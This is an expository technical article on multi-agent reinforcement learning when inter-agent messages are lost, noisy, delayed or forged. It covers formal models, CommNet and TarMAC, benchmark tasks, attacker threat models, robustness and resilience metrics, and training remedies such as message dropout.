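# Multi-agent reinforcement learning when communication is lost, noisy, delayed or tampered with

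## How learning agents use messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs that choose actions, such as the controller of a car or a robot) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers apply it to autonomous driving, sensor networks, robotics and games. Each agent usually observes only part of its surroundings, so many systems let the agents send each other messages and learn how to use them. Most of these methods assume an instantaneous, reliable channel with unlimited bandwidth, which deployed systems rarely have, according to the survey *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A team that depends on its messages can do badly when the channel loses, garbles or delays them, or an attacker forges them.

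### One learner and several

A reinforcement learning agent works in steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the network's weights to raise the expected return

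$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms train two networks side by side: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return to expect and so tells the actor which of its actions were good ones.

With several agents, the next state and the reward depend on what all of them do at once. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the difficulties this creates for learning. An agent cannot see its teammates' observations or policies. Its teammates are also learning, so their policies keep changing, and so does the best response to them. A shared reward does not show which agent earned it. If one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner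 collects another, the team scores a point, which reinforces the first agent's choice to walk away.

Messages help mainly with the first two difficulties. An agent that receives its teammates' observations knows more about the state, and one that receives their intentions can better predict what they will do next.

### The formal model

The standard model of a team with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, set out the version with communication. The environment is in a state $s$ that no agent sees in full. Agent $i$ receives a local observation $o_i$ and adds it to its history $\tau_i$ of past observations and actions. It then applies two policies:

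$$m_i^{\text{out}}\sim\nu_i(\cdot\mid\tau_i,m_i^{\text{in}}),\qquad a_i\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid\tau_i,m_i^{\text{in}}).$$

Agent $i$'s message policy $\nu_i$ determines what it sends, and its action policy $\pi_i$ determines what it does. Both take the agent's own history and incoming messages as input. A protocol $C(m_i^{\text{in}}\mid m^{\text{out}},i)$ turns all the messages sent into the ones agent $i$ receives. The joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ moves the environment to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. All agents receive the same reward $R(s,a)$, and training aims to maximize their expected shared return.

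In this model, a message is an extra input to the receiver's policy, and it need not be true. A communication fault is any difference between the message an agent sent and what the receiver has when it acts. The receiver gets no separate signal that a fault has occurred.

The protocol also determines which agents receive each message. In a broadcast scheme, every agent receives every message, so each has more to process as the team grows. In networked schemes, agents send messages only along the links of a graph, which often connect agents that are close together. In targeted schemes, agents learn whom to send messages to.

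### Centralised training, decentralised execution

In most work on learned messages, agents train together and then act separately. During training, usually in simulation, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent has only its own history and the messages it receives. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) also places no limit on communication between agents during learning, but gives them only a narrow channel at execution.

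Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, give a typical example. A single critic $\hat Q$ takes in the internal states $h_1,\dots,h_N$ and the actions of all the agents, and the weights $\theta_i$ of each policy move along the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid h_i)\;\hat Q(h_1,\dots,h_N,a_1,\dots,a_N)\right].$$

Training raises the probability of actions that the critic rates highly. Because the critic takes every agent's actions into account, its estimates give a much steadier gradient than a separate critic for each agent would. Deployed agents do not need the critic and run without it, so no remaining component has access to both the sender's actual situation and the receiver's.

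A central process can instead keep directing the agents at run time, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (ten agents with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions). Agents can also learn from local information alone, which scales better but makes the moving-target problem most severe.

### Fixed and learned protocols

In a fixed protocol, the designer decides what a message contains. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gives the example of robot soccer players that report their position and proximity to the ball at each step. A person or another robot with a camera can read such a report and compare it with what is happening on the pitch.

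In a learned protocol, the designer fixes little more than the size of the message, perhaps 32 numbers, and the agents learn through training what to send and how to interpret it. If the message is a continuous vector, every operation from the sender's observation to the receiver's action is differentiable, so the training signal at the receiver can pass back through the channel and adjust the sender's network as well. Choosing a discrete symbol is not differentiable, so the sender has to learn which symbol to send by trial and error, as it learns its other actions. The symbols have no prescribed meaning when training begins, as Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*. The agents come to agree on useful meanings, but this is hard because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly and acts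 on it.

The resulting code fits one particular set of networks. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) illustrates the difficulty of interpreting such a code with two cars that must cross an intersection without seeing each other. The cars might be transmitting their exact coordinates at every step, or only announcing when they enter and leave the crossing. Both strategies avoid a collision, and a reader cannot tell from the message vectors which one the cars are using.

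Their account of meaning also makes clear what a receiver can get out of a message. Let $x_a$ be the sender's observation, $x_b$ the receiver's and $z$ the message. A receiver that reasons by Bayes' rule arrives at the belief

$$p(x_a\mid z,x_b)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b).$$

The first factor describes how the sender chooses its messages, and the second describes how the two observations tend to occur together. A human observer who doesn't know the first factor cannot interpret the message. The trained receiver has in effect learned this factor, but only for messages that arrive as sent. If $z$ is changed on the way, the same calculation produces a wrong belief, possibly a confident one, and the receiver can detect the change only if $z$ conflicts with $x_b$.

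Learned messages can be partly interpreted. Andreas and colleagues match each message vector to the human phrase that induces the most similar belief about the sender. For an idealised game with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that if the two beliefs differ by at most $D$ on average (measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions), a rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward through translation. Sukhbaatar and colleagues decoded part of a protocol more directly, by running two cars through a simulated junction and recording the messages whenever one braked. Many vectors were close to zero. Others fell into clusters, and the three clusters they examined corresponded to a car at a particular location (or one of two) and to the other car braking where a collision threatened. These methods can show what a type of message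 usually means, but they require access to the agents and many recorded episodes, and they cannot establish whether a newly received vector is accurate.

### CommNet and TarMAC

Two early designs keep turning up in tests of faulty communication. CommNet, the model of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, has every agent broadcast its internal state vector $h$ and gives each receiver the average of the others:

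$$c_j=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}h_i .$$

A neural network combines the receiver's own state with $c_j$, the average of the messages from the other $N-1$ agents. The average can be taken over any number of messages, and their order doesn't affect it. It also gives every sender the same weight, so an error $\delta$ in one message changes $c_j$ by $\delta/(N-1)$ even if that sender had nothing relevant to report.

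TarMAC replaces the average with attention, a learned weighting. Each message has two parts, a signature $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ that holds the content. The receiver computes a query $q_j$ from its own internal state, and the match between query and signature sets the weight:

$$\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_j\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad c_j=\sum_i\alpha_{ji}v_i ,$$

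where $d$ is the length of the signature. An agent that is looking for something blue can thus give most weight to a teammate whose signature encodes that it is standing on blue, and read the location from the value. The weights sum to one and measure relevance only. Since the sender supplies the signature, a corrupted message can carry a high weight.

The designs also differ in when messages arrive. A TarMAC message reaches its receivers at the next time step, so they act on slightly old information even when the channel is perfect. In the simplest version of CommNet, agents exchange messages twice within a single time step, before any of them acts.

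CommNet and TarMAC are now historical designs. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) already lists many successors that learn when to send messages or learn the communication graph itself. *Beyond tokens* (2026) places CommNet and TarMAC in an older tradition, with a newer counterpart in language models that exchange internal vectors. Xue and colleagues still used both as attack targets, along with a later method, NDQ. Damage to CommNet or TarMAC is evidence about unprotected averaging or attention, but weaker evidence about current systems.

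### The tasks that recur in tests

**Traffic Junction** is the clearest example of a task that needs messages. Cars follow assigned routes through a grid, and at each step a car can accelerate or brake. It sees only the $3\times3$ cells around it. Cars lose 10 points for a collision, and a small penalty that grows with time discourages them from waiting. The easy version has one crossing of two one-way roads on a $7\times7$ grid with at most 5 cars; the hard version has four connected two-way junctions on an $18\times18$ grid with up to 20 cars. Roughly, the cars need to tell each other who is about to enter a crossing. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that CommNet cars succeeded 90% of the time on their standard single junction even when the cars could see nothing.

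The hard version is a different story. Das and colleagues measured these success rates, where any collision makes an episode a failure:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 84.9% | 74.1% |
| CommNet | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| TarMAC, one round of messages | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9% | 97.1% |

On the hard map, CommNet gains less than five points over cars that never communicate. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had found a gap of similar size, with a spread of about six points between training runs. A CommNet team on that map has little performance to lose if its messages merely disappear, so testing it there with lost messages would make it look more robust than it is.

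**Predator Prey** is the name of at least two tasks. In the version that Xue and colleagues used, three predators hunt six randomly moving prey on a $7\times7$ grid, again with a $3\times3$ view. A catch earns the team 10 points but requires at least two nearby predators to attempt it at the same time. In one variant, a failed attempt loses the team half a point. Predators can learn from messages where the prey is and when a partner is about to strike. In the other version, which Das and colleagues took from a method called IC3Net, the prey stands still and the predators only have to find it, so a useful message needs to contain little more than a location. With ten agents on a $20\times20$ grid, CommNet needed an average of 76.5 steps out of a maximum of 80, while a combination of IC3Net and two-round TarMAC needed 35.6.

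In **Food Collector**, agents of different colours move on a plane, and each must gather food of its own colour. Their sensors have a short range, and the team loses reward at every step for food left uncollected. The agents typically share what their sensors detect, so an agent that finds food of another colour can direct the matching teammate to it. Without the message, that teammate would have to search.

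In **Cooperative Navigation**, a team must spread out so that there is an agent at every landmark, without bumping into each other. A useful message gives the sender's position or the landmark it is heading for, since two agents that choose the same landmark leave another uncovered. In the usual form of the task, each agent already observes the positions of all the others, so messages add little unless the experimenter hides some of those positions. Das and colleagues use the same name for a separate task in which four agents search an image for coloured shapes. The value of messages in that task depends on its difficulty. In the easiest setting, agents without communication already succeeded 95.3% of the time, while in the hardest, TarMAC raised success from 69.1% to 85.8%.

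**The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge**, or SMAC, is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. A learning agent controls each allied unit, the game's built-in program controls the enemy, and the team's reward is the damage it inflicts. Units can pass on enemy positions or agree on a target, though how much this matters varies by battle. Maisonhaute and colleagues point to work in which agents that learned independently did well on SMAC, whereas Xue and colleagues chose battles that require communication. In one of these, a scout and two fighters face four enemies, and at the start only the scout knows where the enemies are. If its message fails, the fighters have to search the map.

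### Separate and opposed rewards

If each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, and raising one agent's return may lower another's. IC3Net gives every agent an individual reward and a gate for deciding at each step whether to send a message. In the version of Predator Prey taken from IC3Net, the prey can also be a learning agent. It collects reward only until the first predator arrives, so it does best not to share its location. Zhu and colleagues report that opponents in the IC3Net experiments learned to stop communicating, which protected them from exploitation. With TarMAC's attention alone, agents cannot stop communicating, because every receiver gives every message a weight above zero, so a little of the sender's state always leaks out.

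## Kinds of communication fault and what it means to withstand them

What a receiver has when it acts depends on what its teammates sent and on what happened to those messages along the way. Let $m_{ji}^t$ be the message that agent $j$ sends to agent $i$ at step $t$, and let $\hat m_{ji}^t$ be whatever agent $i$ has from $j$ when it picks its action at that step. $M^t$ stands for all the messages that agents send at step $t$, and $\hat M^t$ for all the messages available to receivers. The channel is a probability distribution over the available messages, given everything the agents have sent so far:

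$$\hat M^t\sim P_c(\,\cdot\mid M^0,M^1,\dots,M^t).$$

A perfect channel gives $\hat M^t=M^t$. The survey *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a narrower form of this map that depends only on the current messages $M^t$. It can describe lost or garbled messages but not late ones, because those were sent at earlier steps.

### Four faults

| Fault | What the receiver has | Source of the change |
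|---|---|---|
| Loss | $\hat m^t=\varnothing$ (nothing) | interference, a broken link, an overfull queue |
| Noise | $\hat m^t=m^t+\varepsilon^t$ | random error $\varepsilon^t$, unrelated to the receiver's policy |
| Delay | $\hat m^t=m^{t-d}$ | the message takes $d$ steps to arrive |
| Tampering | $\hat m^t=f(m^t)$ | an attacker chooses $f$ to do damage |

Besides adding random values to a message, noise can flip bits on a binary channel or combine several messages into one. The survey describes a test in which the receiver gets a "jumbled" message, the sum of everything the other agents sent. With $N$ agents, a CommNet receiver would only have to divide this sum by $N-1$ to recover the average it already uses, but TarMAC's attention needs each message separately.

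The number of steps a delay lasts depends on how often the agents act. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (Talli, Mason and colleagues, 2025) models one sensor that reports to one controller, and rounds a delay of $D_t$ seconds up to $\lceil D_t/\Delta t\rceil$ steps of length $\Delta t$. A lag of 30 milliseconds counts as one full step, whether a step lasts 30 milliseconds or 100. The channel also has a capacity, the longest message that fits into one step. Limited capacity counts as loss or noise rather than a fifth fault, because a sender whose message is too long must either drop part of it or round it off, which acts like noise.

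A simpler model reduces all of this to one bit per link. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), the status $\iota^{ji}$ is 1 if communication from $j$ to $i$ works and 0 if it is "lossy", which in that paper includes interference and delay as well as loss. The receiver gets $\iota^{ji}m^{ji}$. One bit is far easier to estimate from field data than a full distribution, but taken literally, the formula replaces a late message with zeros, even though the message may still hold useful old information. Zeros can also be a valid message (many of CommNet's were close to zero), so a receiver that gets zeros when a message is missing may mistake a failed link for a teammate with little to report.

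### Cases on the boundaries

The line between delay and loss depends on when a message stops being useful. A warning that a car is entering a junction is useless once the car has left. The survey describes a scheme called temporal message control, in which agents stay silent while their message has hardly changed and receivers keep using the last one they got. If a sender has been silent for more than a set number of steps, the receiver marks its message invalid and ignores it. If the channel drops an important update, the receiver keeps using the old message, as it would under a delay, and treats the message as missing only after that limit has passed.

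Noise can destroy all the information in a message even when the message still arrives. If each bit flips independently with probability one half, the received message is statistically independent of the one sent, but the receiver's policy still takes it as input and acts on it.

Noise and tampering can produce identical data. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat replacing a message with uniform random numbers as an attack, the best one available to an attacker that knows nothing about the agents. A failing radio might produce the same numbers. An attacker that records a message and replays it later has the same effect as a congested network. But a defender can assume that natural faults follow a distribution that engineers can measure and average over, whereas an attacker can pick the worst moment and content,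 and change both once the defence changes.

A broken sensor is hard to classify as a communication fault. Suppose an agent's sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there, and the agent reports it in a well-formed message that arrives intact. Strictly, no communication fault has occurred, since the receiver has exactly what the sender sent, but the receiver is no better off than if someone had forged the report. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) includes malfunctioning sensors in its attack model on the grounds that natural errors are no worse than deliberate ones. The channel map can cover such cases if $m$ stands for the message that a working, honest sender would have produced from a correct observation.

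### What an attacker can do

A claim that a team withstands tampering means little without a threat model, which states which messages the attacker can change, by how much, when, and with what knowledge. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) formalizes most of this as separate parts of an attack. One function picks the victim, another picks $k$ of the messages it receives, a third gives the probability of attacking at each step, and a fourth computes the altered messages, which must stay within a set distance of the originals. The attacker wants to do damage without being detected, so it prefers to change few messages, by small amounts, at few steps.

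An attack can be limited by how much it changes each message or by how many messages it changes. Much work on adversarial inputs limits the size of each change, $\lVert\hat m_j-m_j\rVert\le\epsilon$, and may let the attacker change every message. Sun and colleagues instead limit the number of messages changed, and let those change by any amount. Suppose a drone flies to the average of the positions it receives from eight teammates. If every message can be off by at most one metre, the average can also be off by at most one metre. If one message can be off by any amount, so can the average, because an 800-metre error in that message moves the average by 100 metres and a larger error moves it further. Sun and colleagues also point out that a small distance doesn't capture what an attacker would want to do with words or coded signals, since replacing one word in a sentence or shifting a signal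 by a few bits makes a large numerical change that may be hard to spot.

Yu and colleagues also set no limit on the size of a change, but they alter each message with probability $p$, so the number of altered messages varies. With eight incoming messages and $p=0.3$, half or more are altered in about 19% of steps. This violates the assumption of any defence that requires most messages to be unaltered at every step.

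| | Sun and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Standen and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | unlimited | unlimited | limited distance |
| Messages changed | fewer than half of those one agent receives | each with probability $p$ | $k$ of those one agent receives |
| Steps attacked | any or all | random | chosen by the attacker |
| Attacker's knowledge | any | none or full | full |

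Altered messages do damage only by changing what the receiver does. Standen and colleagues therefore separate an attack's success, meaning that the victim picks a different action, from its impact on the team's performance. A successful attack can have almost no impact, because many tasks offer several good actions. For example, a car that passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right still reaches its destination. Counting changed actions can thus overstate the harm an attack does.

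*SoK*, an earlier survey of attacks on learning agents by the same three researchers (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), distinguishes attackers with white-box information (the target's internal workings), black-box information (less than that, such as its outputs) or none. Sun and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one that knows the victim's policy, but also use the term for an attacker that learns by trial and error and knows the victim's reward. An attacker may also know the policy but not the defence around it. Here, an adaptive attacker means one that trains against the defence actually in use, which makes for a harder test.

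Attackers can act during training or during deployment, when the policies no longer change. During deployment, a false message can cause a bad action and leave the team in a bad state. During training, it can also change the network weights, so the damage persists after the channel is clean again.

### The captured sender

An attacker may alter messages in transit or control one of the agents. The 2023 survey lists these separately, as communication perturbation and malicious communication, because a malicious agent can do harm with its own messages, without altering those of other agents.

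Cryptography works well against an attacker on the channel. Encryption hides the content, and authentication lets a receiver check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. Neither helps if the attacker has taken over the sender, because the captured agent holds valid keys and its false reports pass the same checks as true ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of networked household and industrial devices, which often have weak protection.

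The most general captured sender is a Byzantine agent, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, including different messages to different receivers. It may also stay silent or send true messages for a while. Suppose two cars approach a junction from different roads, and a third, compromised car sends each of them a message that the other will brake. Each message is plausible by itself, so both cars drive on. If all messages are broadcast, both cars receive both claims and could compare them, so the Byzantine agent is less powerful.

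Weaker threat models limit what a bad sender knows. The 2025 survey describes a message filter whose threat model includes four kinds of non-cooperative agent (faulty, naive, cautious and omniscient), which differ in how much they know about the team's communication and how it detects liars.

### Faults in observations and actions

An agent with policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid\tau_i,m_i^{\text{in}})$ can suffer faults in three places. A sensor fault corrupts its history $\tau_i$, a message fault corrupts its incoming messages $m_i^{\text{in}}$, and an action fault makes it take an action other than the one its policy selected. Sun and colleagues note that defences against corrupted input carry over to message faults to some extent, because messages are part of the policy's input.

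Message faults still differ from sensor faults in ways that help the receiver. Its own observation remains intact and may contradict a false message. It can also ignore a message and rely on what it senses, whereas an agent that ignores its own sensors has little left to act on. However, message attacks are harder to trace, because a teammate whose messages alone are altered still appears to behave normally, while an observer may notice a hijacked teammate moving strangely.

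Robustness to one kind of fault transfers poorly to others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on tasks such as traffic control and drone swarms, with 13 types of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. Policies that coped with action noise on all agents could fail when a single agent had noisy observations. The experiments did not test disturbances to messages, but the results make it unsafe to assume that a team trained against sensor noise can handle forged messages.

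### Robustness, resilience and stability

Robustness is how little performance falls while a fault is present. Resilience is how far and how fast performance recovers after a fault has done damage. Li and colleagues express each as an expected return, with $u$ a disturbance drawn from a set of possible ones:

$$J^{\text{robust}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\,\mathbb E_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J^{\text{resilience}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

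Robustness is the return the team earns while the disturbance is acting. Resilience is the return it earns from step $t_u$ onward, after the disturbance has pushed it into a bad state $s_u$ and stopped. Neither is measured relative to the team's performance without the fault, so a generally better policy can score higher on both even if it loses a larger share of its performance to the fault.

A team can be robust without being resilient, and vice versa. For example, two search teams might each normally earn 10 points per step. During a radio blackout, the first team is robust and still earns 9, but its members drift out of range of each other. It isn't resilient, because they never re-form and the team stays at 9 after the radio comes back. The second team drops to 2 as soon as the blackout begins, so it isn't robust, but it is resilient because it is back at 10 three steps after the blackout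 ends. Li and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments. Some policies recovered from many different starting states but failed under persistent noise. Others kept working under continuous noise but failed when they began in an unusual state, often because such states were rare in training.

Stability is separate from robustness. In learning, it means that training still converges when the agents' exchanges are faulty, and in control, that the system's state stays bounded. Learners may converge every time on a policy that fails at the first forged message, which is stability without robustness. A system can also be robust without being stable. Suppose delayed messages make the spacing error in a convoy grow by 1% per step. An error of 10 centimetres would grow to 16 centimetres after 50 steps, so a short test would show hardly any loss of performance, but after 1,000 steps the error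 would be about two kilometres.

The literature doesn't use these words consistently. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (2021) calls a group resilient if a bounded change in the environment reduces its performance by no more than a fixed factor, which is robustness in the terms used here. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), on multi-robot systems, defines robustness as withstanding adverse conditions without structural change to the system. A team that keeps working by rerouting its messages around a dead robot would not count as robust under that definition, however little its performance drops.

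### How much of the benefit survives

To measure the damage from a communication fault, one has to know what communication was worth to begin with. The share of its benefit that remains is

$$\rho=\frac{J_{\text{fault}}-J_{\text{none}}}{J_{\text{clean}}-J_{\text{none}}},$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the return on a perfect channel, $J_{\text{fault}}$ the return under the fault, and $J_{\text{none}}$ the return of agents trained and run without messages. Let $J_{\text{clean}}=10$ and $J_{\text{none}}=4$, so that messages add 6. If a fault brings the return down to 7, then $\rho=3/6$, and the team keeps half the benefit. At a return of 4 it keeps nothing. At 2, $\rho=-2/6$, or minus one third, and the team would do better with agents that never communicated.

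The more common measure is the percentage fall from clean performance. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) uses it for teams of four scripted agents on a $20\times20$ grid. In the navigation task, a coordinator tells each agent where to go. In the search task, it assigns zones to search for hidden targets, and in the perception task, the agents pool what they detect. Scores run from 0 to 100. "Stale memory" means an agent's information about the others goes up to 20 steps without an update. The last column applies $\rho$ to the paper's results.

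| Task and fault | No messages | Clean | Faulty | Fall from clean | Benefit retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 500 ms latency | 3.6 | 96.7 | 65.8 | 32% | 67% |
| Navigation, 80% loss | 3.6 | 96.7 | 10.0 | 90% | 7% |
| Navigation, stale memory | 3.6 | 96.7 | 2.5 | 97% | −1% |
| Search, stale memory | 20.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 | 68% | −197% |
| Perception, stale memory | 95.8 | 95.8 | 14.0 | 85% | undefined |

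Stale memory causes a larger percentage fall in navigation than in search, but search is worse off by retained share. In navigation the agents do about as well as they would without messages, while in search they find fewer than half as many targets as agents that never communicate. (The score of 8.7 is calculated from the reported fall of 67.7%.) This result does not support Bansal and Gangwani's own statement that the small value of messages in search limits the damage.

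Negative shares also occur with learned policies. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, strong adaptive attackers sometimes reduced the reward of undefended agents, and of agents trained against attacks, below that of an agent without communication.

The retained share also remains usable when penalties make returns negative. Subtracting 20 from every return in the worked example changes the clean, faulty and no-communication values to −10, −13 and −16. The retained share is still one half, but the percentage formula now gives −30%, which wrongly implies that the fault improved performance.

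The ratio $\rho$ is undefined when messages add nothing and unreliable when they add little. In the perception task they add nothing, so the denominator is zero, though bad messages still do great harm. On the hard Traffic Junction map, CommNet's advantage was 4.8 points, so an error of three points in the faulty score would shift $\rho$ by more than 0.6. In such cases the three returns are more informative than the ratio.

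The baseline must also come from agents trained without messages. Muting a team that trained with messages gives its return under total message loss, which is one value of $J_{\text{fault}}$. In the navigation task, the baseline and the muted team's return are both 3.6 because an agent without instructions is designed to wander at random. A learned policy has no such built-in fallback, and when its messages stop, it may do worse than agents that never had any.

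## Lost messages

When the channel drops a message, the receiver's network still needs a value for that input, and designers often use zeros. If the channel never failed in training, the network never had to act on its own observation with zeros in place of a message, so training did not determine how it responds to that input.

*Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2020) describes an early design in which each agent estimates the value of every available action from its own observation, then adds its teammates' messages, which are also lists of one number per action. In the paper's example, an agent's own estimates for three actions are (1.8, 0.1, 1.2). A teammate's message of (−1, 2, 4) changes the totals to (0.8, 2.1, 5.2), so the agent picks the third action. With zeros in place of the message, it would pick the first. Training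 fits only the totals to the returns, so an agent's own estimates may not rank the actions sensibly without the messages.

### Independent losses and bursts

The simplest model of loss drops each message with the same probability, whatever happened to the one before. Real wireless losses tend to come in bursts, because a fading signal or a congested router affects many messages in a row. The usual model for this is the Gilbert–Elliott channel, which switches between a good state and a bad one. It drops messages with probability $p_g$ in the good state and $p_b>p_g$ in the bad. At each step it moves from good to bad with probability $P_{gb}$ and back with probability $P_{bg}$. As Talli and colleagues set out, the average loss is

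$$\bar p=\frac{p_g P_{bg}+p_b P_{gb}}{P_{gb}+P_{bg}}.$$

A bad spell lasts $1/P_{bg}$ steps on average. A technical memo from the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, recommends controlling such models through the error rate and the expected burst length, because engineers can measure both directly.

Two channels with the same average loss rate can behave very differently. Suppose that one drops each message independently with probability 0.2. The other drops no messages in its good state and every message in its bad state, and it stays in the bad state with probability 0.8 per step. The probability of moving from bad to good is then $P_{bg}=0.2$, and an average loss of 20% requires a good-to-bad probability of $P_{gb}=0.05$.

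| | Independent | Bursty |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 20% | 20% |
| After one loss, chance of losing the next four | $0.2^4$ = 0.16% | $0.8^4$ = 41% |
| Average length of an outage | 1.25 steps | 5 steps |
| Outages per 1,000 steps | 160 | 40 |
| Outages of five steps or more, per 1,000 steps | 0.26 | 16 |

A receiver that misses a message for one step can often act on slightly old information, because the situation has hardly changed. After five steps without a message, a teammate may have crossed the map. If a team trains with each message having an independent 20% chance of being lost, an outage that long occurs only about once in 4,000 steps, so the team has little chance to learn how to handle it.

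### Dropping messages in training

The oldest remedy is to train agents with some messages missing. During training, *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) sets each incoming message to all zeros with probability $p$. It drops whole messages, because dropping individual numbers within them worked less well, and it never drops the agent's own observation. With $N$ agents, training samples from $2^{N-1}$ combinations of present and missing messages. At execution, the method multiplies the weights on the messages by $1-p$, so that a full set of messages has the same average influence as the partial sets did in training.

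Dropping messages during training was meant to speed up learning as well as make agents robust. A receiver with many teammates has a large input and learns slowly, and dropout made it learn faster. In a pursuit game with eight pursuers, agents that received every message did worse than agents with no communication, even on a perfect channel. Dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 gave the best results. When Kim and colleagues broke half the links after training, the agents trained with dropout still did better than those trained with every message and those trained with none. When they broke all the links, the agents trained without messages did best.

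This may be because messages are dropped independently. At a drop rate of 0.2, an agent with seven teammates loses all seven messages at once with probability $0.2^7$, or about one step in 78,000. Training at that rate therefore gives the agent practice with a few missing messages but very little with complete silence.

### Reusing the last message

When a teammate's message is lost, Temporal Message Control reuses the last one received. This works only if the two messages are close, so Zhang and colleagues add a training penalty on the squared difference between an agent's current message and its recent ones.

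When two actions are nearly tied, even a small difference between an old message and the current one can change which action the agent picks. In one of the paper's examples, the old message gives totals of (2.8, 2.9, 0.3) and the current one would give (2.9, 2.8, 0.3), so the agent wrongly picks the second action instead of the first. A second training term therefore rewards a wide gap between the totals of the best and second-best actions.

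For their tests, Zhang and colleagues sent 100,000 packets at a time between two small computers over Wi-Fi. Losses averaged 1.5% under light traffic, 8.2% under medium traffic and 15.6% under heavy traffic, and the team fitted a model of losses that come in bursts. In StarCraft battles, two earlier methods that sent messages selectively and filled gaps with zeros won no games under heavy loss. A team of agents trained with light loss won 60% of its games in one battle under light loss, but only 2% under heavy loss. Temporal Message Control did best throughout. In a separate check at medium loss, 93% of the lost messages sent within six steps of the last delivered message were very close to that message.

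The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the buffer alone, because none of the competing teams had one. Under the protocol, a sender whose message hasn't changed repeats it only after about six steps, which is also about when the receiver's copy expires. If the channel drops that repeat, the receiver may have nothing from that teammate for another six steps.

### Learning with a prior over the channel

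Dropout amounts to a guess about the channel. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* makes the guess explicit as a model that predicts the status $\iota^{ji}$ of each link, which a designer can write by hand or fit to field data. During training, the method uses the predicted status to change the reward:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\alpha\,\iota^{ji}\,I_{\text{low}}(m^{ji};a^i)-\beta\,(1-\iota^{ji})\,I_{\text{up}}(m^{ji};a^i)\Big].$$

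Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the receiver's action $a^i$ from the message $m^{ji}$. The method rewards high mutual information on working links and penalises it on failed links. Exact mutual information is hard to compute, so two extra networks estimate bounds on it. The method raises a lower bound to push the true value up and reduces an upper bound to push it down. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small (0.01 and 0.001 in the chase task described next).

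The penalty makes the most sense for a garbled message that still reaches the receiver. A message that never arrives can't influence the receiver's action, so any remaining connection between the message and the action must come from what both agents observe.

In the main test, predators with a limited view chase a prey and earn reward for touching it. All the methods build on MADDPG, a standard actor–critic algorithm with centralised critics. "Heavy loss" below means the strictest of three distance limits on communication. The priors method trained with a generic prior, in which messages are dropped at random at a rate of 0.2.

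| Trained with | 3 agents, clean | 3, heavy loss | 6 agents, clean | 6, heavy loss | 9 agents, clean | 9, heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 75.9 | 1.5 | 138.5 | 3.8 | 83.4 | 5.8 |
| Dropout 0.2 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 77.7 | 21.0 |
| Dropout 0.5 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Priors method | 134.7 | 138.0 | 131.8 | 122.1 | 78.2 | 83.2 |
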